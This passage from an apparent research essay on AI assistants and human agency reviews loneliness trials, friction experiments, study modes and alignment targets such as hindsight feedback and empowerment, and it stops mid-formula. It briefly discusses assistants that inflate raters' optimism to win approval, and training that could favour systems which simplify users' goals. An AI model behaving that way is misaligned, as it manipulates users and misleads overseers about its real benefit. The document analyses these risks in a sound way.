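Tests of what people can do alone, such as Liu and colleagues' fraction problems, don't rely on people's opinions of themselves. They work best for skills with right answers. For choices without a clear right answer, such as a decision about a loan, researchers can test parts of good judgement. For instance, they can give people one side's account of a quarrel and count how many reasonable explanations they think of for the other side's behaviour.

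In a test, researchers also set the goal and decide when people work on it. The man might write an excellent refusal when a researcher asks him to, yet never start one at home. To detect a loss of initiative, researchers have to observe what people start without being asked.

Testing people without the assistant also doesn't show what it enables them to do, which may matter most to someone like the woman with chronic fatigue. Researchers therefore need to measure what people achieve with it as well.

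### Taking the assistant away

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days and were instructed to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a way of talking (typing, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

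People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may well talk longer. The researchers did assign participants to voice or text. At the same amount of use, voice users were slightly less lonely and dependent than text users, though this advantage faded among heavy users.

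Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show the effect of using one compared with not using one. On average, participants became a little less lonely and socialised a little less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an unusually high or low score to score closer to average the next time, whatever happens in between. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline includes any dependence that developed during that week.

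In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from existing users. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for conversations on other devices. Because the one-day comparison group had also agreed to stop, the two groups were equally willing to give up AI at the outset.

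The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by an estimated 0.10 baseline standard deviations. This effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the 14-day group was less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the estimated difference was 0.16 in the same direction. During the 14 days, people in the 14-day group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Their mood and working hours didn't measurably change.

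About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When the 14-day group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. An assistant may therefore reduce contact between people by answering practical questions well, even if most users aren't looking to it for company. However, 42% of the answers reported little or no change.

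Participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break from AI to be good for them may have answered accordingly. People in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for staying away from AI, compared with $5.71 in the other group. The study included only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of those who rely on it most. Removing the whole assistant also can't show whether any effect came from its speed, completeness, agreement, constant availability or anticipation.

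### Asking people whether they feel in control

Zhao's team also used a need-satisfaction scale, which comes closer to measuring agency than a loneliness scale does. Such scales are based on self-determination theory and measure how autonomous, competent and close to others people feel. At the end of the two weeks, the groups didn't differ clearly in autonomy or competence. Two weeks after that, both scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher in the group that had gone without AI for longer.

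By then everyone was free to use AI again. The 14-day group said they were using it less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. Going without AI may have taught people that they could manage without it. They may also have felt proud of completing a hard challenge, although pride should have been strongest at the end of the 14 days, when the scores showed no clear gain.

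A scale of this kind measures how competent someone feels, which can be higher or lower than their actual competence. If an AI agent answers someone's messages and they count its work as their own, they may feel more competent while becoming less so. Someone who has just started writing without help may feel incompetent because they are learning. The scale is most useful alongside a test of what the person can do.

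### What conversation logs reveal

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Logs record what people asked for but seldom show what their values are, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. A language model rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the results.

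| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

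Signs that a distortion had actually happened were rarer, appearing in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for beliefs and 1 in 5,600 for actions. The researchers regard these figures as minimums because few people go back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

The severe rates are less certain than they look. When Sharma's team compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Small errors also matter more when counting rare cases. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 1 in 1,300 rate. The team warns against treating the rates as precise.

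The rates also describe conversations, not people. If severe distortion of beliefs were equally likely in every conversation, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have this chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^500 ≈ 0.32

If a few vulnerable people account for most of the severe conversations, their risk is far higher than 32% and nearly everyone else's is close to zero. Researchers can't tell whether this is the case by analyzing each conversation separately.

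The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the rise continued gradually for months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer obvious errors, fewer people may have left ratings to complain, so personal conversations made up more of the sample.

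Surveys and chat logs can give very different results for the same users. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main use, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who also shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

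*Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* cites the contrast between 92.9% and 11.8% as a finding about students, but the participants were users of a role-playing service, who may have regarded some of their romantic chats as fiction. Another figure in the paper casts doubt on the 92.9%. Among people who didn't name companionship as their main use, 47.8% had such a conversation. For the overall figure to be 92.9%, at least 86% of those who shared chats must have named companionship.

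People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users (a coefficient of −0.48), while those who used it more intensively reported higher wellbeing (0.27). When Zhang and colleagues measured companionship from the chats, the link with intensity disappeared but the link with companionship remained. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't establish the direction of cause that Stanford HAI suggests in the headline of *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion.

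Following people for longer helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries, which found that loneliness may lead people to chatbots for company and that this may in turn make them lonelier. Even with a longer study, a divorce or a move to a new city could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

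### How many people a study needs

A study that is too small can easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of d = 0.20 requires about 390 people per group. Halving the effect to d = 0.10 quadruples the number required, to about 1,570 per group.

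Zhao and colleagues chose their sample to detect effects of at least 0.3, yet their main result was 0.10. This is less surprising because they measured the same people before and after, which removes much of the variation between individuals and makes smaller effects detectable. If people's scores at the start and end correlate at r, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 800 people per group instead of 1,570. The study had less than half that many, although surveying them several times added some precision. When a small study finds an effect that is barely statistically significant, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because a lower estimate would not have been significant. The reported p-value for loneliness, 0.028, is compatible with a reduction of about 0.01 to 0.19.

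Dropout can bias a result as well as make it less precise. In Zhao's experiment, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the survey after two weeks, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the one-day group had less money at stake. If the people who left the one-day group were those whose loneliness had fallen most, the experiment would overestimate that group's loneliness and therefore the benefit of the break from AI.

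A rough calculation shows how strong this bias would have to be. Suppose the one-day group had kept another 11.6% of its members, which would have equalized the groups' completion rates at 85.9%. Those people would have made up 11.6 / 85.9, or 13.5%, of its finishers. To produce a false difference of 0.10, their loneliness would have to have fallen by 0.10 / 0.135 ≈ 0.74 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed. That is a large gap, so uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it.

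### Novelty and changing standards

New things are often exciting or annoying only at first. Kirk's relationship-seeking chatbots would have looked much more appealing in a one-day study than they did after a month, while people gradually warmed to the colder versions. A developer who trains on first impressions would therefore favour qualities that users soon tire of. Giving up AI is also a novelty, and any excitement about it should have faded during Zhao's two-week experiment, but the difference in daily social contact between the groups grew.

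People's standards can also change, so the same answer on a questionnaire no longer means the same thing. In January the man rates his own messages 5 out of 7. After a year of reading the assistant's polished versions, he may give himself a 4 even though he writes as well as before. A similar change in standards may explain the lower social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

Researchers can check whether participants' standards have changed by asking them to rate the same fictional person each time they rate themselves. If participants read about someone who writes a clumsy but honest refusal, and rate that person's skill lower in December than in January, their standard has risen. Researchers can then adjust the participants' self-ratings to account for the change.

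### A trial that lasts a year

The experiments by Fang, Kirk and Zhao each followed people for about a month. A year without AI would be hard to arrange, because paying participants $40 a week would cost $2,080 per person and the people who agreed would be unusual. A more practical trial would recruit people who already use an assistant and randomly give half of them the ordinary version and the other half a version that differs in one respect, such as acting only when the user asks. Everyone would receive the same payment.

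| When | What participants do | What this could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Rate a few conversations chosen at random | Appeal, and how fast novelty wears off |
| At the start, after six months and after a year | Go three days without AI, then write a difficult message, work on an unrelated puzzle for money, and explain the other side of a quarrel | Changes in skill, persistence and judgement |
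| At the same three points | Complete a need-satisfaction scale and rate the same fictional people | Changes in felt autonomy and competence, and in standards |
| Every three months | Reread decisions from three months earlier and say whether they would make them again | Regret |
| All year | Share conversation logs, if they consent | Who starts each task, and how much users change what the assistant drafts |

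The three days without AI would give participants time to get over any annoyance at losing it. The people judging the messages wouldn't know which version each participant had used. At the start, participants would write down some goals of their own, and at the end they would say which ones they had reached, dropped or changed, and why. Without these answers, the trial couldn't distinguish people who had lost control of their lives from people who had sensibly stopped practising something.

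The researchers would have to name one main outcome in advance, such as the combined score on the three tasks without AI. With twelve unrelated outcomes and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The trial would need about 800 people in each group at the end to detect an effect of 0.10 on an outcome that correlates at 0.7 with its starting value. If 30% drop out, it would have to start with about 1,150 in each group, or 2,300 in total. People who stop using their assigned version should still take the final tests, because leaving them out would bring back the problem of uneven dropout.

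Suppose that after a year, users of the ordinary assistant give it higher weekly ratings but do worse on the tasks without AI, regret more of their decisions, and have dropped more goals without being able to say why. That would be good evidence that the ordinary assistant had reduced their agency compared with the other version. If they instead did worse on the tasks but reached more of their goals and stood by their decisions, they would have lost some ability to manage alone, but many might reasonably consider that a fair exchange.

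## What happens when friction is added on purpose

Most experiments that deliberately make an assistant slower or more demanding last only about an hour, but they can help settle whether people benefit from making an effort before getting help or simply from having to wait.

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked 398 people to write at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of two favourable sources and two critical ones. Ninety-nine people wrote without AI, and 98 had an ordinary chatbot that would write text for them from the start. The other two groups began with a guiding version of the same model, which helped them develop their own essays but didn't write for them.

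### Effort or waiting

In one of these groups, 107 people could each use the ordinary chatbot only after their draft stated a position and gave at least one argument for it. A program checked the draft, and a dial showed how close the person was to unlocking the chatbot. The researchers call this engage-to-unlock.

People in the engage-to-unlock group have to state a position before getting full help, so they also have to wait for it. If they do better than users of an ordinary chatbot, either the thinking or the wait could be the reason. The researchers therefore added a time-matched group of 94 people, each of whom had the same delay as someone in the engage-to-unlock group, whatever they wrote. The wait is enough if these two groups do equally well, but the thinking matters too if the engage-to-unlock group does better.

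Making people wait for the chatbot often didn't get them to write. In the time-matched group, 60 people received the ordinary chatbot before they handed in their essays. When they received it, only 22 had stated and supported a position, and 16 had written nothing, though some of those 16 may have been reading or thinking.

Afterwards, without AI help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

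| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to the assistant | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied from the assistant | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

Both delayed groups copied much less than users of the ordinary chatbot and spent over four minutes longer writing. On these measures, it made little difference whether people had to earn the help or just wait for it. The effort requirement seems to have had other effects, since people in the engage-to-unlock group sent more messages than the time-matched group (d = 0.39) and judged the passages about three minutes faster (d = 0.30), with no clear loss of accuracy.

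When they spotted a flawed passage, they were also better than users of the ordinary chatbot at saying what was wrong with it (90% correct compared with 78%), but they didn't clearly spot more flawed passages. Of all the flawed passages, including those they missed, they correctly explained 44%, compared with 38% for users of the ordinary chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance.

Su and colleagues suggest that people who think about a topic early have less to work out later. The group without AI fits this explanation poorly, since its members did all their own thinking and still spent 21 minutes on the passages. Discussing the topic with the guiding chatbot may have helped more than the effort itself. Those discussions may also explain much of the drop in copying, because users of the ordinary chatbot never had the guiding version. More than half of the people who unlocked the ordinary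 chatbot through their own effort never sent it a message.

The comparison between effort and waiting is weaker than the researchers intended. They recruited the time-matched group separately instead of randomly assigning people to it, and a faulty timer kept 14 of its members from getting the ordinary chatbot. The experiment also can't show whether anyone's ability grew. People judged the passages on their own, but they did so right after writing and from the same sources, and nobody wrote a second essay without help.

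People who had to earn the help reported more effort than users of the ordinary chatbot (5.15 compared with 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but they weren't clearly more frustrated. For the man with the insistent friend, an assistant like this would withhold its draft until he had written that he was refusing and why. That might take him a minute, and he would find out whether he had a reason.

### Six kinds of friction

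*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six obstacles that affect every exchange with a chatbot. Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with each obstacle, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They then rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

| Friction | What the user had to do | Ownership (1–5) |
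|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Work from questions, because the chatbot gave no answers | 4.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 3.92 |
| Less is More | Build the paragraph from replies of one sentence | 3.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| User Echo | Draft a tentative answer before seeing the chatbot's | 3.04 |
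| Hold Reveal | Hold down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys to read the reply | 3.00 |

The feeling of ownership averaged 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot and 4.71 for people writing alone. All six frictions increased workload and time. Think Multiplier took about 6.6 minutes per paragraph, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary chatbot. All six also took longer on average than writing alone, so anyone who mainly wanted to feel ownership of the paragraph would have done better to write it without the chatbot.

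Later in the session, after an interview and 50 sums to clear their short-term memory, participants tried to recall what they had written. They scored 0.88 out of 1 for the paragraphs they had written alone, 0.38 for those from the ordinary chatbot, and about 0.78 for those from Elenchus. This tested their unaided memory of their own text, not whether they would write the next paragraph any better.

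User Echo was the only friction that didn't clearly improve recall. It made people contribute an idea first, then gave them fairly complete prose they could adopt. Chen and Gero suggest that one contribution at the start may not be enough if the assistant then does the rest.

Reactions depended on what people wanted from the chatbot. Elenchus helped one participant decide what to think about, but frustrated another who already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information. One person objected that supplying 100 words to get back 50 was "not a good trade-off". Timer Lockout annoyed people by hiding a reply before they had finished reading it, and one participant became preoccupied with the "sudden loss of info" instead of the argument.

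### Friction that prompts thought and friction that costs time

In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish two kinds of friction. They argue that cluttered screens and slow responses use up attention without helping anyone understand the task, while useful friction makes people deliberate, for example by showing them where several AI systems disagree. The paper proposes this kind of design but doesn't test it on users.

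Friction that only slows people down can still lead them to do more of the work themselves, because it makes the assistant less worth using. Timer Lockout improved recall and ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot, probably because people couldn't paste the hidden text and often found the chatbot too much trouble. "I just wrote it myself", one participant said. But this kind of friction doesn't help people do the work well, and it leaves those who can't manage alone worse off.

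This kind of obstacle doesn't necessarily build skill either. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had to pay more for help did no better when they later worked alone.

The value of a delay also depends on how much time people have. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiayin Zhi, Harsh Kumar and Mina Lee in which early access to a language model supported critical thinking when people were short of time, but could impair it when they had enough time.

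### Making people decide before they see the answer

Research on friction meant to make people think began before ChatGPT. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, features that push people to reason about a problem, for example before they see an AI's recommendation. These features reduced overreliance, the tendency to accept an AI's advice even when it is wrong, more than explaining the recommendations did. The experiment measured only decisions people made with AI, so it doesn't show whether they later decided better alone.

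People tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less. Similarly, people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial found the challenging assistant less helpful.

Cognitive forcing helped most among people high in need for cognition, roughly meaning those who enjoy thinking hard. The people most likely to accept whatever an AI recommends may therefore benefit least from cognitive forcing.

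Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT, reports a smaller drawback in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*. In one of her studies, people who met small delays or prompts to review the output while creating content with AI caught more errors and took little extra time. People often don't notice when friction has improved their work, however. This study, too, measured behaviour during the task. Gosline warns that people "acclimate quickly", so friction that makes them stop at first may lose its effect, which an hour-long experiment can't detect.

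### How people adapt

Some participants in Chen and Gero's study adapted in ways that kept them thinking. With Less is More, one participant asked separately for the advantages of nuclear power, its disadvantages and ways to overcome them. With User Echo, participants often stated a real position of their own and then asked the chatbot to develop it. When the friction only restricted access, participants asked for shorter replies they could take in before the text disappeared.

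Others followed the rule but defeated its purpose. Under Think Multiplier, one participant padded requests with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. Chen and Gero don't count how many people did something similar, so the study shows only that workarounds appear within minutes.

Makers of tutoring software have long had to deal with learners who exploit a program's help to get through a problem without learning from it. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) discusses this behavior, which Ryan Baker and colleagues have called "self-regulated non-learning" because it can take some planning. The same may be true of a user who works out the least effort needed to get past an obstacle. Engage-to-unlock can also be exploited this way, because a person can satisfy the program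 with one careless opinion and one weak reason.

When Chen and Gero asked participants to design their own chatbot, many wanted to switch between questions and direct help. Switching would avoid much of the annoyance, but it would also let people turn the friction off whenever it became hard.

### Study modes

Study modes already add friction on purpose. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT in July 2025. It guides students through a problem with hints and checks of their understanding, and they can turn it off at any time. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train this behaviour directly into its main models once it had learned what works best.

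OpenAI later tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources without AI. In neuroscience, where technical problems cut into study time, the difference could have been due to chance. The exams didn't measure how long students retained what they had learned. Because the comparison group had no AI, the trial can't show whether study mode works better than ordinary ChatGPT.

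Some students used study mode more than others during the 40-minute sessions, and OpenAI gives no figure for how many switched it off. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports up to 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people test what they know, but not how many of those conversations take place in study mode. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether students keep the mode on when a deadline is close.

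Google's trial in Sierra Leone used a similar feature, Guided Learning. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), 69% of the students in the AI classes used it for at least the 12 hours requested, and only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers. But teachers planned and led the lessons, and students shared devices in pairs, so these figures are weak evidence of how a student would use it alone at home. Students in the AI classes also gained more on a test without AI than students in ordinary lessons, but that comparison doesn't show whether Guided Learning works better than ordinary Gemini.

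Students who started with stronger mathematical skills gained more, just as cognitive forcing most helped people who already had an advantage. Each standard deviation of initial skill added about 0.20 to the average gain of 0.26. On that estimate, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one below gained about 0.06.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to use friction of this kind, with 7,200 students. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using AI tools designed by their own instructors either immediately or a term later. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. On exams without AI, students in the AI classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval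 0.06 to 0.59), and their satisfaction with the course didn't clearly change.

This is good evidence that demanding tools can be associated with better unaided performance over a whole term. It can't separate the effect of friction from the effects of the simulations, role-plays and practice exams that instructors also built. Friction was also hard to maintain. One professor changed a chatbot's instructions several times, but it kept answering the discussion questions.

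Performance during practice is a poor guide to how much students learn. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial raised practice scores by 127%, according to The Hechinger Report, but did not raise exam scores. *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of statistics students, found that those who used AI in a guided way did no better in practice than unrestricted users but averaged 70 on the final exam, compared with 56. That gap could be due to chance, and the researchers grouped students by how they had actually behaved, so the guided users may have been more diligent anyway.

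Restriction may not be necessary. Sebastian Gallegos gave students advice on using a course assistant for learning. The advice raised their final-exam results by 0.21 standard deviations and made the assistant seem more useful to them. But similar advice didn't improve the exam results of the language students in the review by Contractor and Reyes. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises an experiment in which 334 students prepared for an economics exam with a textbook alone or with one of two kinds of access to a GPT-4 tutor. According to the summary, unrestricted access improved learning.

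### Proposals to limit friction

If an assistant questions every request, people will stop using it or stop reading the questions. *Pingquanqi (平权器)* (Yu Wang, 2026) therefore proposes a "friction budget" of up to three redirections and two counterarguments per session, after which the assistant would return to its standard mode. Wang presents this as part of a design framework and has not tested it on users.

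A fixed limit on redirections would protect people from endless obstruction, but the workarounds in Chen and Gero's study suggest that someone who wants a finished answer could quickly dismiss three redirections to get it. The limit would also be the same whatever a person's reason for asking.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets a related limit on how many optional questions an agent may ask when acting on a user's behalf. The agent should save these questions for cases where the answer would change what it does. Required steps, such as getting explicit confirmation before a consequential action, don't count towards the limit. The limit is meant to save the user's attention rather than build ability, but the same rule could help in choosing which friction to keep. For example, an agent with one question left for the man with the insistent friend could ask whether he would still refuse if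 the friend offered to repay the first loan, instead of asking how to sign the message.

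## Whether alignment targets should include friction and non-anticipation

An alignment target is what a developer trains an AI system to aim at, such as user approval, stated instructions or long-term benefit. In most of the friction experiments, researchers restricted an assistant for one task or one course. A developer who built the same restriction into the alignment target would affect everyone who uses the assistant, including people who will never have to manage without it.

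### An illustration with 20 spreadsheets

A hypothetical trainee accountant has 20 spreadsheets to build, ten during her training and ten after it. With an assistant, she has a 0.95 probability of getting each one right. Alone, her probability starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.04 with each spreadsheet she builds alone during training. Her skill stays fixed after that. These numbers are made up for illustration.

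If she works alone throughout her training, she can expect 6.8 successes (0.50 + 0.54 + … + 0.86), and her skill will reach 0.90. The table shows her expected successes over all 20 spreadsheets.

| | Last ten with help | Last ten alone |
|---|---|---|
| First ten with help | 9.5 + 9.5 = 19.0 | 9.5 + 5.0 = 14.5 |
| First ten alone | 6.8 + 9.5 = 16.3 | 6.8 + 9.0 = 15.8 |

Full help wins if it never ends, and practice wins if she has to do the last ten alone. If she does k of the last ten alone, the totals are:

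help during training: 19.0 − 0.45k

practice during training: 16.3 − 0.05k

These are equal at k = 6.75, so practice is the better choice if she has to do at least seven of the last ten alone. Good teaching lowers that threshold. If hints let her get 80% of the training spreadsheets right while learning just as much, the threshold falls to four.

The result also depends on her having to learn during training. If she could learn just as fast afterwards, she could take full help first and practise later, for 9.5 + 6.8 = 16.3 successes, compared with 15.8 from practising first. So a developer needs to show that people may need a skill one day, and also needs some reason to think that they couldn't easily learn it then.

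### Long-run benefit and hindsight

A target of long-run benefit generalises this calculation. The developer trains the assistant to maximise:

E[u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …]

Here u is how well things go for the user at each step, E means the expected value, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. Even a mild discount can remove the case for practice. If each spreadsheet counts 5% less than the one before (γ = 0.95), full help scores slightly higher even when the accountant has to do all of the last ten alone.

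Deciding what u should measure is harder. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's choices reflect addiction, social pressure and passing fads as well as their values. Economists have proposed ways to filter out distorted choices, but each filter depends on an outside judgement about what counts as distorted. If the man with the insistent friend has an assistant write every refusal, his requests look the same whether he is delegating sensibly or has lost confidence in his own words.

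A developer can avoid some of this by asking people what they think after they have seen how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, do so with simulated outcomes. In ordinary training, a rater who has just read an answer has to guess whether following it will go well. The two kinds of rating estimate different things:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the rater believes after the conversation

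hindsight value = expected benefit, given outcomes that a separate simulation predicts

An assistant can raise the foresight value by making the rater too optimistic, but this won't raise the hindsight value if the simulation predicts outcomes without using what the assistant told the rater.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping advice with 200 people. Participants needed a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot which products had it. Right after the chat, they rated a chatbot trained on immediate feedback at 3.74 out of 5 and one trained on hindsight at 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase had the feature, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

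A buyer notices a missing feature soon after unpacking the television, but a lost skill may take a year to show. To protect agency with this method, a simulation would have to predict how well the man could refuse his friend after a year of using the assistant's drafts. Researchers can't yet predict this. If the simulation wrongly assumed that finished answers make people helpless, the developer would end up with an assistant that withheld help for no good reason.

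### Empowering the user

Another possible target is people's control over what happens, whatever they want to do with it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) calls this empowerment and measures it with mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another:

empowerment = E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here aₜ is what the person does at time t, sₜ is the situation then, and s⁺ is a future situation. Say the man is equally likely to grant the loan or refuse it. If his decision determines the outcome, I is 1 bit. If his agent sends a refusal either way, I is 0 because his decision has no effect.

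An assistant can maximise someone's empowerment without knowing what they want. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for how well people do on average. One assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. Assistants trained to maximise empowerment cleared obstacles for simulated people and helped them cook in a video game, but they were not tested with real people.

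Real goals are less evenly spread, and some of them reduce a person's options. Having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but the paper warns that an assistant shouldn't hinder them from having one for that reason. It also points out that anyone could reverse the formula's sign to build an agent that reduces an opponent's control.

Empowering one person can take control away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't organise their own work. In the paper's simulations, an assistant moved boxes around a grid to empower its user while a bystander pursued separate goals. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not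 always do more harm, and the choice of objective made a large difference.

The formula is also a weak guide to the growth of agency because it measures control with the assistant present. A man whose assistant perfectly carries out every decision counts as highly empowered, even if he could no longer write to his friend without it. To protect the man's own abilities, a developer would have to extend the formula to future situations in which the assistant is absent, like the accountant's last ten spreadsheets.

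*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) uses empowerment to decide where a coding assistant should stop. The assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and leave the next real decision to the programmer. To prepare the training examples, the researchers use a language model to estimate how likely each piece of a human-written program is, then keep the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.50, the combined probability after each piece is 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.46. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

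In a trial with 18 programmers, which used a much lower threshold, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained assistant, and programmers accepted a larger share of them (8.1% compared with 6.2%). The trial did not measure what the programmers learned. Beginners may need to practise writing predictable code. An expert will gladly let an assistant write the standard opening lines of a program, but a newcomer who never writes them may not learn what they do.

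### Training an assistant to make people reconsider

Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) make friction the alignment target in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*. They use the word more narrowly than most writers on the subject, to mean a prompt that slows a conversation down so that people re-examine their beliefs. Such a prompt is useful when collaborators hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to their task, and it need not favor either belief.

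Their training objective sets two policies, or rules for choosing what to write, against each other:

min over π_φ, max over π_f: E[P(f ≻ φ | x) − β KL(π_f ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π_φ ‖ π_ref)]

Here x is the conversation so far, φ is a description of the conflict between people's beliefs, and f is an intervention. P is the probability that an expert would prefer the intervention to leaving the conflict as it is. KL measures how far each policy has moved from the original model, π_ref, and β sets its weight. π_φ learns to find conflicts that are hard to resolve, while π_f learns to write interventions that experts would still prefer. In practice, one model learns to do both.

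People rarely intervene like this. When 500 groups discussed a logic puzzle, they averaged about 3.5 such interventions each, so Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o write many more for training. GPT-4o also judged the results, and on the logic puzzle it rated the trained model's interventions above the starting model's in 76% of cases, compared with 71% for a model trained with a standard method. Nath and colleagues have not yet tested the model with people, and they warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration. They suggest allowing an intervention only when the task is at risk of failing, or limiting how often the model may intervene.

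This target could improve judgement without requiring more work from the user. An assistant trained this way might ask the man what he actually knows about why his friend hasn't repaid him, and still write the refusal for him.

### Protecting agency separately from intentions

Following a user's intentions may not be enough if the assistant also changes them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people with simpler goals are easier to satisfy. Training that rewards only satisfaction would therefore favour systems that simplify people's goals, even if those systems never lie or seek power. The paper proposes a separate term for agency. In simplified form, for one person, the assistant chooses the action a that maximises:

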